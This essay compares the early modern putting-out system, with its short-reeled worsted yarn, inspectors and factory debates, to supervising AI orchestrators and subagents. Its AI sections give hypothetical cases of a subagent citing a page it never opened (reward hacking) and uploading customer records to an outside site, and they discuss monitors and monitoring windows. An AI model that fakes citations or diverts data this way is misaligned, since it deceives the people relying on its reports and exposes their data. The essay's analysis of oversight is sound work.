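# Supervising work split among many AI subagents, and what the putting-out system suggests about it

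## What splitting a task hides from the person who ordered it

In the putting-out system, a merchant owned the raw material and paid people, usually by the piece, to work it up at home. The system was common in European textiles from the late Middle Ages until factories displaced it in the nineteenth century, and merchants also used it for shoes, locks and small gun parts. Companies that use artificial intelligence now divide some large jobs in what looks like a similar way. One AI model splits the job into pieces, other running copies of a model do them, and the first model combines the results. Neither the merchant nor the AI customer watches the product being made, so both need another way to tell whether the work was done properly.

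### Wool in other people's cottages

The English worsted industry is a clear example of the putting-out system. Worsted is a cloth made from long, combed wool. Styles, in *Spinners and the Law* (2013), describes how the manufacturer sorted the combed wool by the fineness of thread he wanted and delivered it by weight to spinners, mostly women, who worked at home for piece rates. Muldrew (2011), in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, writes that women and children spun nearly all the woollen yarn used in English cloth. An outworker is someone who works at home on material belonging to the merchant who put it out, such as a woman in Swaledale, in the Yorkshire hills, spinning wool that belonged to a manufacturer near Bradford.

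That spinner might live forty or fifty miles from the owner of the wool. Weaving needed far more spinners than weavers, so manufacturers had to search a wide area for them and relied on agents, often shopkeepers, to hand out the wool. The spinner returned her yarn in hanks, which are coils of a set length. In Yorkshire a hank was usually 560 yards, wound as 560 turns of a reel one yard around, and the number of hanks in a pound of yarn measured its fineness. Finer spinning was harder and paid better. In the early 1770s, yarn at twenty-four hanks to the pound earned about a quarter more than yarn at eighteen. A pound of wool spun to the higher standard should have come back as 13,440 yards of thread, and somebody had to either measure that length or trust that it was right.

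The manufacturer still owned the wool after it left his hands. Styles points out that the work had to be checked each time it passed from one stage of production to the next, and that checks were expensive when wool was uneven, tools were imprecise and workers differed in skill.

### A market report in pieces

Suppose a company that makes electric bicycles asks an AI agent for a report on its markets in Asia and Europe. An agent is a model that can search the web, open files or run programs over many steps without a person directing each one. This agent acts as the orchestrator, the model or program that splits a task, hands the pieces to subagents and assembles the results. A subagent is a model instance that gets one piece of the task, with its own instructions and limited context. One subagent might research Asian sales, another European sales and a third competitors' prices, while a fourth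 checks the citations.

Splitting work this way is ordinary. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both now ship products in which a lead agent can start subagents and assemble what they return. Anthropic's own research tool has a lead agent with separate subagents for searching and for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. The bicycle company's split by continent resembles one that Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends because research into Asian trends and research into European trends need no shared material. The same guide gives three main reasons for splitting a task: a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant text builds up in its input, several subagents can search at once, and some jobs go better with specialised instructions and tools.

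Context is the text available to a model instance while it works. The Asia subagent's context consists of its instructions and any pages it has opened, but not the company's conversation with the orchestrator. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the orchestrator can pass information to a subagent only through the written instruction, and it receives only the subagent's final message. Suppose the company mentioned that it sells nothing above €2,000, and the orchestrator left this out of the instruction. The limit would then be missing from the Asia subagent's context, and the subagent might return a careful report on bicycles that cost more.

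Information is also lost as results come back. The subagent may read forty web pages and send back two paragraphs, which the orchestrator may shorten again before the company sees anything. This can happen at more than one layer. In the current version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, subagents can start their own subagents, down to a fixed depth.

The merchant had no equivalent of the trace, the stored record of what an agent read, wrote and did. The Asia subagent's trace would list its searches, the pages it opened and the text it produced along the way. Anthropic's kit keeps each subagent's transcript in a file separate from the main conversation and by default deletes it after thirty days. So a record of how the work was done usually exists, at least for a while. But somebody still has to read it, and a company that wanted a ten-page report is unlikely to want to read several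 hundred pages of transcript as well.

### Four things that can go unseen

The person who orders divided work can lack information about four separate things, and a check that settles one may reveal nothing about the others.

The finished work may not show whether the worker diverted any of the inputs. A spinner could keep a few ounces of the manufacturer's wool for herself. An AI subagent may hold a computing budget, passwords or confidential files. Suppose the bicycle company gives the Asia subagent access to its customer database so that it can compare the company's sales with the market's, and the subagent uploads the customer records to an outside website that draws charts. The company receives a good chart, but the chart doesn't show where the records went. An input counts as diverted here if it goes somewhere its owner had not agreed to, even if the worker had no motive like the spinner's.

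Another question is whether each piece is good: whether the hank holds 560 yards of thread as fine as the manufacturer specified, or whether the figure for electric bicycle sales in India is correct. In principle this is the easiest of the four to settle, because the buyer has the piece, but checking it takes time and a standard. The worsted manufacturer had a numerical standard, while a company that asks for "the main trends" has hardly any. Adding an AI checker does not supply one. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to see whether an output is good will approve it without properly checking.

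A good piece can also hide how the worker produced it. Two subagents might return the same sales figure when one found it in official statistics and the other guessed. Anyone who inspects only the figure will pass both, though the guesser is likely to be wrong next time. Methods matter especially when a worker can exploit a flaw in the check to pass without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the orchestrator accepts any number with a link beside it, a subagent can link to a page it never opened. Similarly, a spinner could wind yarn on too small a reel, and a manufacturer who counted the threads in the hank would still find the right number.

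Finally, good pieces may not add up to the right whole. Suppose the Asia subagent counts Turkey as part of Asia, and the Europe subagent counts it as part of Europe. Either choice is defensible and both sales figures are accurate, but when the orchestrator adds them together, it counts Turkey twice and overstates the market. This is an integration failure, a fault that appears only when pieces that each passed inspection are put together. Such failures are common in software. Vals AI tests agents on building complete web applications, work that divides naturally into parts such as a database and the screens a user sees, and says its scoring picks up "bugs at the seams" between them. Similarly, a weaver could spoil a length of worsted by using two lots of sound yarn of different fineness side by side, because the individual threads stayed visible in the finished cloth.

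Some failures of this last kind happen because information never reaches the subagent that needs it. The Europe subagent might find that a new tariff is about to shut out a large Chinese manufacturer, which bears directly on the Asia section. It has to report this to the orchestrator, which must recognise that it matters and pass it on to the Asia subagent. Anthropic observes that critical details are often "lost or summarized away" after several such handoffs.

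### Monitors and how much they see

A monitor is a person or model that reads actions or traces to flag or block bad ones. The bicycle company could have an analyst or a second model read the Asia subagent's trace. Large developers combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, then uses a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, and ends with human response.

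A monitoring window is how much a monitor sees at once. It may be one action, one agent's run, or the whole team's work, and the bicycle report shows why the difference matters. A monitor that sees single actions could catch the upload of customer records and block it before the data left. It would probably miss the unopened link, since writing a link is an ordinary thing to do. To catch that, the monitor needs the subagent's full run, so it can compare the links in the final message with the pages the subagent opened. The double counting of Turkey is visible only to a monitor that sees both subagents' runs, or both results with their definitions attached, because each run looks fine by itself. A wider window costs more because the monitor has more to read.

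### Two claims that pull in opposite directions

Historians disagree about what made putting-out attractive to employers, but Styles reports in *Embezzlement, industry and the law in England, 1500–1800* (1983) that there is "virtual unanimity" about its main disadvantage for them, which was the difficulty of supervising workers, and embezzlement in particular. Some have argued that supervision, more than better machinery, was the reason some employers moved work into factories, a claim that Styles thinks is easy to exaggerate. If it is right, employers who could not see what was happening in scattered cottages solved the problem by gathering the workers in one place.

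Some AI safety proposals instead divide the work more finely to make it easier to oversee. One of them, factored cognition, breaks a hard problem into small questions, each answered by a worker who sees little else. A person may be unable to judge a two-hundred-page analysis but able to judge whether one paragraph follows from another, and a worker who knows little about the larger task has less opportunity to steer it. Everyday engineering uses a modest version of the same idea. Anthropic advises that restricting a subagent's tools reduces the risk of unintended actions. For example, a subagent that can only read documents cannot alter them by accident.

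The claim that splitting the work caused the merchant's trouble may not directly conflict with the claim that it could cure the AI customer's. Putting-out combined a narrow job with a distant worker, and a factory could keep the job narrow while removing the distance. An AI pipeline also makes the pieces narrow but can keep a trace of every step, which might give its owner the benefits of small pieces while still letting them see how the work was done. A sceptic would answer that a trace nobody reads is little better than no trace, and that narrow pieces hide faults like the double-counted Turkey however good the records are. Which view is closer to the truth could well depend on which of the four unseen things is at stake.

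The comparison with the putting-out system may hold only in part. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose research on human organisations as a starting point for managing AI agents, but they do not expect all of it to transfer. Agents do not have people's incentives and motivations. An operator can also roll an agent back to an earlier point and run it again, which a manufacturer could not do with a spinner to find out where missing wool had gone.

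Eight cases test the two claims, three from history and five from AI. Worsted spinning comes first because employers spent two centuries trying to enforce a measurable standard on workers they could not watch, and left a long legal record of the attempt. The move of textile work into factories bears directly on whether employers centralised work to oversee it. Gun parts made to match a gauge, a physical template of the required size, add the problem of fit, because parts from separate workers had to go together in one weapon.

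Among the AI cases, experiments in factored cognition divide work into the narrowest parts. A million-step puzzle and a proof by a thousand agents suit this approach, because each piece of work in them is definitely right or wrong. Teams in which each agent knows something the others don't are a much harder setting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one such exercise, in which the facts all the agents share favour the wrong choice and the decisive facts are scattered among individual members. Another case, in which cheating spread through a shared work record, concerns how agents did their work rather than what they handed in. The last case is AI laboratories' monitoring of their own agents, where the traces exist but are hard to read.

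## Worsted spinners and their inspectors, 1550–1800

Employers in the English worsted trade complained about short yarn from soon after the industry began to grow quickly, around 1600, until machines took over spinning two centuries later. Each district had a customary length for a hank, and anyone with an accurate reel and some patience could test one. It was harder to get somebody to do the testing, and then to get employers to act on the result when their competitors did not.

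Employers used the term "false and short reeling" for the fraud of returning yarn in bundles that held less than the standard length. False reeling meant giving a reel of the right size too few turns, and short reeling meant using a reel that was too small. Styles found an example of each in Lancashire court records for the same day in June 1785. Betty Dagnell, a labourer's wife from Prescot, had reeled a hank 35 yards short on a proper reel. Ellen Atherton, a widow from nearby Huyton, had reeled one 15 yards short on an undersized reel. If the reel explains all of Atherton's shortfall, its circumference was only about an inch too small.

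### What a short hank was worth to the spinner

In the earlier example, a Yorkshire manufacturer wants a pound of wool spun into 24 hanks, or 13,440 yards of thread. If every hank is 35 yards short, like Dagnell's, the pound yields only 12,600 yards. The missing 840 yards are as much thread as an ounce of the wool should make.

The spinner could take her gain as wool or as easier work. If she spun to the fineness ordered, 12,600 yards would use fifteen ounces, and she could keep or sell the sixteenth. If she used the whole pound, she could spin a thicker thread, which was easier. Her yarn would then run at 22.5 hanks to the pound, although the manufacturer was paying for 24. She could also do some of both. The figures below ignore any waste in spinning.

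| What comes back | Hanks counted | Actual length | Weight | True hanks per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 24 | 13,440 yards | 16 oz | 24 |
| Short hanks, an ounce of wool kept | 24 | 12,600 yards | 15 oz | 24 |
| Short hanks, coarser yarn | 24 | 12,600 yards | 16 oz | 22.5 |

A manufacturer who only counted hanks would catch neither the missing ounce nor the coarser thread. If he also weighed the yarn, he would find the missing ounce but not the coarser thread, because in that fraud a full pound went out and a full pound came back. To catch it, he had to measure the length of yarn in each hank. Counting the turns would show that Dagnell had wound 525 instead of 560. But a spinner whose reel was 2¼ inches too small around could wind all 560 turns and still leave out 35 yards, so the manufacturer also had to measure the loop.

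Measuring length alone was not quite enough, because a skilled spinner could in principle draw the full 13,440 yards out of fifteen ounces by spinning finer than the order required, though this was harder work than her employer was paying for. Length and weight together determine the yarn's average fineness, but they don't show whether the thread is even.

Checking yarn was tedious. Rewinding one pound on a yard reel took 13,440 turns, and the wool at stake might be worth a few pence. The spinner did the original measuring herself, often on a reel staff, a rod with a crossbar at each end that cost little and had no counter. Better reels made a snapping sound after a set number of turns or had a dial like a clock's, but they were more expensive. According to a letter of 1616, every market town in Norfolk had two iron pins in a post, half a yard apart, for buyers to test yarn.

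Employers in the woollen trade also put wool out to spinners, but they seldom complained about reeling. Styles thinks the product explains most of the difference. Finishers raised a nap on woollen cloth, which hid uneven threads that would have shown in a pure worsted. Woollen spinners often earned by the weight of yarn they returned, and its exact fineness mattered less. Many of them also carded the wool (brushed out the fibres), which made theft easier to hide because they could blame a loss on waste or make up the weight with oil. So woollen employers worried mostly about missing wool, rather than about length as worsted employers did.

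English law at first gave a worsted employer little help against a spinner who kept some of his wool. She had not committed larceny, because he had lawfully handed it to her. He could sue for damages, but it was not worth suing a poor woman over a few pence. Parliament therefore passed a series of statutes that let Justices of the Peace, the local magistrates, decide such cases quickly and cheaply. The first to deal with reeling, in 1609, covered only part of Essex, and an Act of 1703 extended the offence to the whole country. A spinner convicted under that Act owed double damages, and if she could not pay, she faced fourteen days' hard labour and a whipping.

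### Norwich bought its yarn and Essex made its own

An employer had to want to use these laws, and that depended partly on who had to weave the short yarn. In Norwich, the master weavers, about five hundred of them in 1719, mostly ran small businesses and bought their yarn from master woolcombers and yarnmasters, who employed spinners across Norfolk, Suffolk and beyond. This arrangement suited a city that made a huge and constantly changing range of fabrics, because specialist suppliers could keep up with orders for many kinds of yarn. But a yarnmaster who sold short yarn got his money and never had to weave with it. Checking the yarn took time, and if he was strict, his spinners could go to a master who was not.

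The Norwich weavers responded by policing the sellers. Their company, a guild of employers, had the power to search for bad yarn as it entered the city or went on sale, confiscate it, and fine whoever had brought it. The weavers left the middlemen to deal with the spinners. The middlemen fought these searches in the courts for much of the seventeenth century, and in 1693 they asked Parliament for a company of their own. They argued that nobody could check the work of so many spinners, and that dismissing a dishonest one achieved nothing because another master would take her on. The weavers answered that checking was easy and that the middlemen knowingly allowed the fraud.

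Styles thinks both arguments had some merit. The middlemen could probably have checked at least some of the yarn. But when masters were competing hard for spinners, dismissing or prosecuting one might well have hurt the master more than her. Because short yarn was so common, he concludes that masters often tolerated it.

In Essex the same firm usually employed both the spinners and the weavers. Colchester had between fifty and a hundred manufacturers in the early eighteenth century, each employing an average of sixteen to twenty-six weavers and many more combers, spinners and finishers. If an Essex manufacturer accepted short yarn, his own cloth suffered, and he had no yarn seller to fine. So the Essex manufacturers pursued the spinners directly, and got a clause into the 1609 Act that set the dimensions for reeling in six named towns. Magistrates could order a spinner who reeled short to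 compensate her employer or, if she was too poor, could impose corporal punishment.

The records are too thin to show whether this worked better than the Norwich searches. Styles could not find out whether anyone used the reeling clause of 1609, and he attributes the gap to lost records, so it is not evidence that employers ignored the law. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a firm that both spun and wove had a reason to care about length that a Norwich yarnmaster lacked. Such a firm might still decide that catching its spinners was not worth the trouble, as many Yorkshire firms did in the 1770s.

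### Yorkshire's volunteers, 1764–1776

Yorkshire's worsted industry started late and then grew very fast. The Victorian historian John James, in an extract published as *John James on the Worsted Industry’s Migration to Yorkshire, 1857* (2017), put the value of the West Riding's worsted manufacture at £1,400,000 in 1774. James describes farmers giving up their land for the trade, and many schools that taught women and children to spin. Spinners were still scarce whenever business was good. They outnumbered the combers and weavers by more than three to one, so each extra loom required several more spinners. Manufacturers were also moving into finer cloths that needed better yarn.

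In 1764 a group of well-connected manufacturers and merchants set up a private association to enforce the law on reeling. Members' subscriptions paid for prosecutions and, for the first time in this industry, the salaries of at least two full-time inspectors to find offenders. The idea probably came from Scotland, where a public board had employed inspectors of linen yarn since 1748 and had recently appointed more. Yorkshire's inspectors made a modest start. The *York Courant* reported eighteen convictions in 1764 and 1765, which is almost certainly an undercount.

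The scheme was weak because any manufacturer could leave it. He would save his subscription, and he could attract spinners by letting them know that he did not look closely at their hanks. Overlooking the shortfall in the example above was in effect a pay rise, since it gave the spinner an ounce of wool in every pound, or a lighter day's work, at the same official piece rate. Manufacturers who kept prosecuting risked losing workers to him. By 1776 inspection had collapsed, and a Leeds newspaper explained that most manufacturers were afraid to prosecute in case their spinners turned against them and left. The scheme's promoters were seeking an Act of Parliament at the time, so the newspaper may have exaggerated, but the Norwich middlemen had described the same pressure eighty years before.

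Soderlund (2006), in *Resistance from the Margins*, treats the taking of yarn and wool as the most important form of everyday resistance among Yorkshire's hand spinners, who used it to supplement their money wages. Styles focuses more on employers and why they enforced the rules at some times and not others. The two accounts are compatible. Spinners could get away with short hanks partly because employers who needed them knew the spinners could work elsewhere.

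### Milder penalties in East Anglia

The yarnmasters of East Anglia copied Yorkshire's subscription scheme in 1768, and it lasted there. The *Norwich Mercury* reported one conviction for false and short reeling in 1766, none in 1767, eighteen in 1769 and twenty-seven in 1770.

East Anglia differed from Yorkshire in at least two ways that probably mattered. First, the Norwich industry had stopped expanding, so a strict master was less likely to be left without spinners. Second, the middlemen appointed inspectors because their customers, the Norwich weavers, insisted on it. The weavers were in a stronger position than in the 1690s. By the 1770s about a sixth of their yarn came from Ireland, and a small group of large merchant-manufacturers increasingly dominated the city's trade, which may have made it easier for them to act together.

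Local members of Parliament then had the punishment reduced, even though the campaign against fraud was still under way. Since 1749 magistrates had been able to sentence a short reeler to fourteen days' hard labour and a whipping, with no option of a fine. An Act of 1774 replaced this, for a first offence, with a penalty of five shillings. According to its preamble, the old punishments were so severe that they discouraged employers from prosecuting and put honest people off spinning.

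Five shillings was still a lot of money to a spinner. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, puts spinners' pay in the Eastern Counties at 4d. a day late in the century, down from 7d. or 8d. forty years earlier. The fine would take fifteen days' earnings at the later rate and about eight at the earlier ones. But an employer could ask for it without having a woman whipped over a few pence of wool, so he might be willing to ask more often.

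Styles sees the 1774 Act as the end of a shift from harsh punishments meant to terrify people to milder ones that inspectors enforced much more systematically. Inspection may not have been the only cause. English courts were giving up the public whipping of women during the same half-century, so Parliament might have softened this law even without inspectors.

### The Act of 1777

After the Yorkshire scheme collapsed, its original promoters asked Parliament for a compulsory version. The Worsted Act of 1777 covered Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire. Under it, manufacturers elected a committee at a general meeting, the committee nominated inspectors, and magistrates licensed them.

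Under the Act, the committee's expenses and the inspectors' salaries came out of the drawback, a partial refund of the excise duty on the soap that worsted manufacturers used. A manufacturer who disliked inspection could no longer save money by resigning, because he helped pay for it either way. And since the inspectors answered to a committee for the whole region, they could inspect his spinners' yarn too, however lenient he wanted to be. A spinner who resented a fine therefore had less to gain by changing masters, and a strict manufacturer no longer had to choose between good yarn and enough spinners, or at least not to the same degree.

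Historians have often explained the Act as a response to a new problem, arguing that a booming industry had spread its spinning so widely that it lost control of quality. Styles accepts that labour shortages mattered in Yorkshire but points out that employers had been making the same complaint since the early seventeenth century. In 1621 the House of Commons approved a bill to punish short reelers. It failed only because the session ended suddenly, and Parliament met in just four of the next eighteen years. Guilds such as the Norwich weavers' company handled some of the work until they faded in the 1720s. After 1688 Parliament met every year and became willing to set up local bodies for narrow purposes, such as running a turnpike road. The state also built an efficient excise service. A scheme like that of 1777 would have been very hard to run in 1621, however common short yarn was.

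*Crime, Custom and Culture*, a study of law enforcement around Huddersfield, notes that the inspectors could enter and search premises but could not arrest anyone. The inspectors also worked out of their employers' sight, so they too needed supervision. The committees borrowed their methods from the excise, which had spent a century learning to manage officials who travelled alone. Inspectors followed regular circuits from village to village and kept exhaustive written records, and the committees monitored their performance. They were also well paid and worked full time, unlike many of the guild searchers before them.

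These precautions were better at exposing a lazy inspector than at protecting a spinner from an unfair one. The committee could prosecute her but could not try her, so her protection depended on the magistrate. By the middle of the nineteenth century, when the system was mostly dealing with factory workers and weavers, employers in the West Riding often heard these cases as magistrates. *Crime, Custom and Culture* cites Worsted Committee registers in which 88 per cent of cases ended in conviction when both magistrates were textile manufacturers, and 70 per cent when neither was. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not prove bias.

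### What the convictions counted

The new inspectors got results within eight months of the Act becoming law. On 14 and 17 November 1777, one magistrate convicted 72 people from sixteen places and fined each five shillings. Thirteen of them lived in one village, West Scrafton. The names are listed in local newspaper reports transcribed in *Newspaper Extracts*, on Thoralby Through Time, a village history site in the Yorkshire Dales.

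Styles reports that Cheshire recorded eight convictions in total for false and short reeling of worsted yarn from 1770 to 1774. It averaged fifty-six a year from 1778 to 1782, when the statutory inspectors were at work. The West Riding's records are less complete but show well over two hundred convictions in 1780 alone.

An inspector who found short yarn still had to connect it to a person. In 1781 a magistrate in the North Riding fined Mary Chapman of Hackforth and Richard Taylor of Carlton for refusing to say who had reeled two pounds of worsted. Each paid five shillings, the same fine the reeler would have paid for a first offence. For a conviction, someone had to measure the yarn, someone had to identify the spinner, and a magistrate had to be convinced.

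For that reason the figures reflect enforcement much more than fraud. Convictions in Cheshire rose to thirty-five times their earlier annual rate, but spinners are unlikely to have become thirty-five times more dishonest in under a decade. The early 1770s produced few convictions even though, by the employers' own account, inspection was breaking down and masters were tolerating short hanks to keep their workers. Few convictions could therefore accompany a great deal of fraud, but they could also occur because spinners who expected an inspector might start winding full hanks. Telling these apart would require measuring hanks chosen at random before and after 1777 and comparing the average shortfall, and Styles reports no such measurements. The inspectors evidently caught many more people than individual masters had, but how much the yarn improved is uncertain.

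Parliament passed similar Acts for Suffolk in 1784, for much of the East Midlands and the Isle of Ely in 1785, and for Norfolk and Norwich in 1791. These Acts are some evidence that other employers valued the system, but several of the counties already had voluntary inspectorates that worked reasonably well, and their committees may mainly have wanted the reliable income from the soap refunds. Soderlund takes a less favourable view of what policing achieved in Yorkshire, and argues that its limitations helped push manufacturers towards new machines and new ways of organising spinning, which soon put the hand spinners out of work.

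## Why textile work moved into factories

The machines that put Yorkshire's hand spinners out of work mostly stood in mills, where an owner or overseer could watch people spin, so new machines and closer supervision arrived together. Supervision may have been what made mills profitable, in which case employers solved the problem of short hanks and missing wool by bringing workers into mills. But if the profit came from the machines, the overseer may have mattered much less.

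According to *The Coevolution of Technology and Organization* (Langlois, 1996), a merchant who put work out checked the product, for instance by weighing yarn. A factory owner, or a supervisor he hired, watched the work itself, including when people started and whether they stopped to talk. In cottages, the head of the household supervised family members and perhaps a few hired hands in the same way. Putting everyone under one roof let the owner take over this supervision, though he did not always do so.

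### Marglin's bosses and Landes's machines

The best-known argument that oversight explains the move into factories is the economist Stephen Marglin's. His *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) denied that factories won because their technology was better. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) sets out his reasoning. Merchants had already split production into small tasks and kept to themselves the knowledge of where to buy materials and sell the product, so outworkers could not easily do without them. But the merchants could not decide how long or how hard anyone worked, or stop people keeping some of the material. A factory owner could do something about both.

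Marglin's point depends on the difference between profit and efficiency. Suppose a foreman keeps a weaver at her loom for a third longer each week, and she makes a third more cloth for little more pay. The owner's profit rises, but an hour of weaving produces no more cloth than before.

The historian David Landes replied to Marglin in 1986. He accepted that employers wanted more control, and Marglin had taken much of the argument about it from an earlier book by Landes. But Landes thought that wanting control was not enough to move work into factories, because dispersed work was so cheap. Langlois lists some of the reasons. Country people had spare time between busy seasons on the land, and those who grew some of their own food could accept lower wages. They often owned their tools, so a merchant had few fixed costs to cover when trade was bad. Landes thought only powered machinery saved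 enough money to outweigh these advantages.

Hand workers provide a test of the two accounts. If Marglin was right, employers should have profited by moving people and their hand tools into supervised buildings, and many should have done so before powered machines were available. If Landes was right, supervised hand factories should have been rare or short-lived, and each branch of textiles should have moved indoors at about the time it got a powered machine.

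### Workshops with hand tools

Some employers gathered hand workers into workshops when the material was especially valuable, such as Spanish wool, or when quality was especially hard to control, which suggests that oversight was sometimes worth paying for. But Langlois notes that there were few such workshops when putting-out was at its height. He concludes that for most goods the losses from embezzlement were smaller than the savings from cheap, flexible labour.

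*Factory Discipline* (1999), a chapter for a UC Davis economics course, describes employers who tried and failed to run factories with hand-powered equipment in trades such as handloom weaving and framework knitting (making stockings on a hand-worked frame). In knitting, workshops with almost no supervision spread instead, and by the 1840s probably more than 30,000 knitters worked in them. A knitter rented a frame worth 120 shillings for a shilling a week and was paid by the piece. The owner collected about 43 per cent of the frame's value each year whether the knitter was fast or slow, so he had little reason to supervise. One worker said there was "no regular superintendence whatever". Employers complained that they wanted more control but had to offer freedom to attract workers.

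Henry Houldsworth, a cotton manufacturer, ran both hand-worked and powered factories. In Manchester in 1795, his spinners worked mules, machines that spun many threads at once, by hand. They earned piece rates, did little on Mondays and Tuesdays, and worked very long hours at the end of the week. By 1816 he was enforcing a strict 75-hour week in his powered mills in Scotland, although women who picked cotton by hand there could still come and go as they wished. Houldsworth said that steady work was always important, but less so for a hand spinner, who tied up much less capital. He is only one employer, but his example suggests that bringing workers into a factory under an employer was not enough to make strict supervision worthwhile.

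The history of weaving also fits Landes's account better. Spinning moved into mills from the 1770s, while handloom weavers and stocking knitters kept working at home or in small workshops for decades. Merchants could not see what home weavers did with their yarn, just as they could not see what home spinners did with their wool. If embezzlement drove spinning into mills, it should have driven weaving into them at about the same time.

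In the 1840s, hosiery employers still relied on the law to protect their materials and equipment. The Hosiery Act of 1843 punished workers who failed to return materials on time in the same way as those who pawned or embezzled them. It let owners inspect their workers' workshops. It also protected a rented frame from seizure if the knitter fell behind with the rent on his home, a real danger when so much of the owners' equipment was in other people's houses. These employers evidently cared about losing material, but had not yet found it worthwhile to bring everybody into a factory to prevent it.

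### Machines that fitted in a cottage

The timing supports Landes, but not all of the new machines needed a mill. The spinning jenny, a hand-worked machine from the 1760s that spun several threads at once, first spread in Lancashire cottages, in versions with 12 to 16 spindles. Workshops later used larger jennies.

Berg points out that the water frame Arkwright patented in 1769 was small and had a handle, and that a replica in London's Science Museum spins well. The machine is nevertheless the usual example of one that needed a factory from the start. A writer she quotes suspects that Arkwright kept the small version out of cottages because people there would have copied it. His partnership licensed the machine only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. If so, an owner's desire for control helped create the early mills, as Marglin's account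 would suggest, although Arkwright worried more about his patent than about his spinners. The motive is a guess, but the small machine shows that spinning by water frame could have developed differently.

Power did not always require a factory either. Langlois mentions "cottage factories" in the silk industry, where people worked at home using power from a central source, though he thinks the arrangement was barely possible. He also cites the economist Axel Leijonhufvud, who asked why the factory system survived the arrival of small electric motors if a shared source of power defined it. Landes's explanation would be stronger if work had moved back into people's homes then.

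The disappearance of fraud in cotton yarn is harder to interpret. Styles reports that false and short reeling became an important issue in Lancashire's cotton industry in the mid-eighteenth century, when yarn was scarce, and that the rapid change to yarn spun on jennies and frames after the 1760s quickly resolved it. Mills could have helped by having overseers watch the reeling, but many of the jennies were in cottages, where spinners were no easier to watch than before. More plentiful yarn may have been enough, since manufacturers can refuse short hanks only when they have other offers. Comparing hanks from cottage jennies with hanks from jenny workshops would help separate the effect of supervision from that of the machine.

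### What theft and handovers cost

The economist Oliver Williamson gave a different organisational explanation for factories in 1980. He compared ways of arranging work by their transaction costs, which are the costs of passing goods from one person to the next and checking that each has done what was agreed. A merchant had to pay to move wool between cottages, for half-finished work lying idle, and for inspection at each handover, and he also lost some of the material. A factory could reduce all these costs, and managers who saw the whole process might notice where a better machine would help. Williamson agreed with Marglin that organisation mattered more than technology, but he thought factories saved real resources and did not simply take more from workers.

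This can explain the factory only if the savings covered the costs the factory added, including higher wages. The saving from preventing theft may have been smaller than it looks. Langlois cites the economic historian S. R. H. Jones, who argued that merchants expected some embezzlement and paid lower rates to allow for it. If so, an employer who stopped the theft might have had to pay his spinners more to keep them.

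Factories did not end theft. Styles says workers went on pilfering materials in them, and *Embezzlement, industry and the law in England, 1500–1800* gives earlier examples from other shared workplaces. Naval dockyards were notorious for the theft of wood, rope and canvas. Miners took coal from the pits, and employers in small workshops were particularly suspicious of their apprentices. Yorkshire's worsted inspectors ended up dealing mostly with factory workers and weavers.

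These examples do not show how much the average worker took, so factories may still have reduced theft. But an employer who moved his workers indoors still had to guard his materials.

### Why mills fined people for being late

*Factory Discipline* (Clark 1994), the journal article on which the UC Davis chapter builds, asks why factory owners were so strict about hours and behaviour. Between 1805 and 1813, workers in one early cotton mill paid fines for dancing, for looking out of the window and, in one case, for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". Such strictness is puzzling because many factory workers earned piece rates, so anyone who wasted an hour already lost an hour's earnings. Workers also disliked the rules so much that employers had to pay them extra to accept them.

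Clark's estimates suggest that having everyone in the mill at the same time, the usual explanation for factories, saved too little to explain how they could afford their higher piece rates. Clark imagines two weaving mills, each of which gets 66 hours' worth of output a week from every worker. One requires six 11-hour days and punishes lateness. The other opens for 13.2 hours a day and lets people come and go as long as they finish the same amount by the end of the week. The second mill needs more supervision, more coal and larger stocks of half-finished work, so that nobody has to wait for an absent colleague. Clark estimates that this would have cost only about 3 per cent of the wage bill, whereas factories paid about 17 per cent more per piece than domestic workers earned with the same techniques. The result also counts against Williamson, since smaller stocks were one of the savings he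 stressed.

Clark thinks strict discipline was profitable because it made people do more work. Factory workers earned about 60 per cent more per week than domestic workers using the same techniques, but only 17 per cent more per piece, which means they produced about 37 per cent more each week (1.6 / 1.17 ≈ 1.37). Clark puts the increase at about a third.

The extra work was worth more to an employer who had expensive machinery. In Clark's model, a worker's weekly wage in a competitive market is w = ve − F, where e is effort, v is the value of each unit of effort, and F is the weekly cost of the equipment. Suppose a worker produces 15 shillings of value a week with hand tools that cost almost nothing. If she works a third harder, the employer can raise her wage from 15 shillings to 20, an increase of a third. If she instead produces the same value on a machine that costs 5 shillings a week,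 working a third harder raises the wage he can afford from 10 shillings to 15, an increase of half, because the machine costs the same however much she uses it. The larger raise might persuade her to accept factory rules when the smaller one would not.

Strict rules should have appeared where there was a lot of expensive machinery if Clark is right, or where work passed through many stages if coordination was the reason. The potteries had little machinery, but one piece of earthenware could pass through 29 hands. Clark calculates that letting potters keep their own hours cost at least as much, relative to wages, as it would have cost a weaving mill. Yet potters kept that freedom well into the twentieth century. Pin-making had 14 steps, but at Warrington in 1843 fewer than half the workers turned up on Mondays.

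The size of the fines also fits Clark's explanation. A weaver who was five minutes late might lose two hours' pay. According to the UC Davis chapter, a mill could have stayed open an extra hour for latecomers and charged them about nine minutes' pay for each hour they were late, even if only a tenth of the workers were irregular. Fines as large as the weaver's make more sense as a way to force people to work regular hours than as a charge for the trouble caused by lateness.

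One step in this argument is odd, because a weaver who wanted higher earnings could have worked longer at home, and a relaxed mill could have set a higher weekly quota. Clark argues that people lacked the self-control to do it. Starting five minutes late once makes no noticeable difference to Saturday's pay, but doing so repeatedly does. In Clark's account, workers therefore in effect hired the factory owner to make them work harder, though Clark admits that this part is speculation. Marglin would say that it was the owner who wanted the extra work. Clark replies that workers could choose between employers, since the parish of Manchester alone had 182 working cotton mills in 1838. That is a reasonable answer for adults, but less so for the forced labour that some early mills used.

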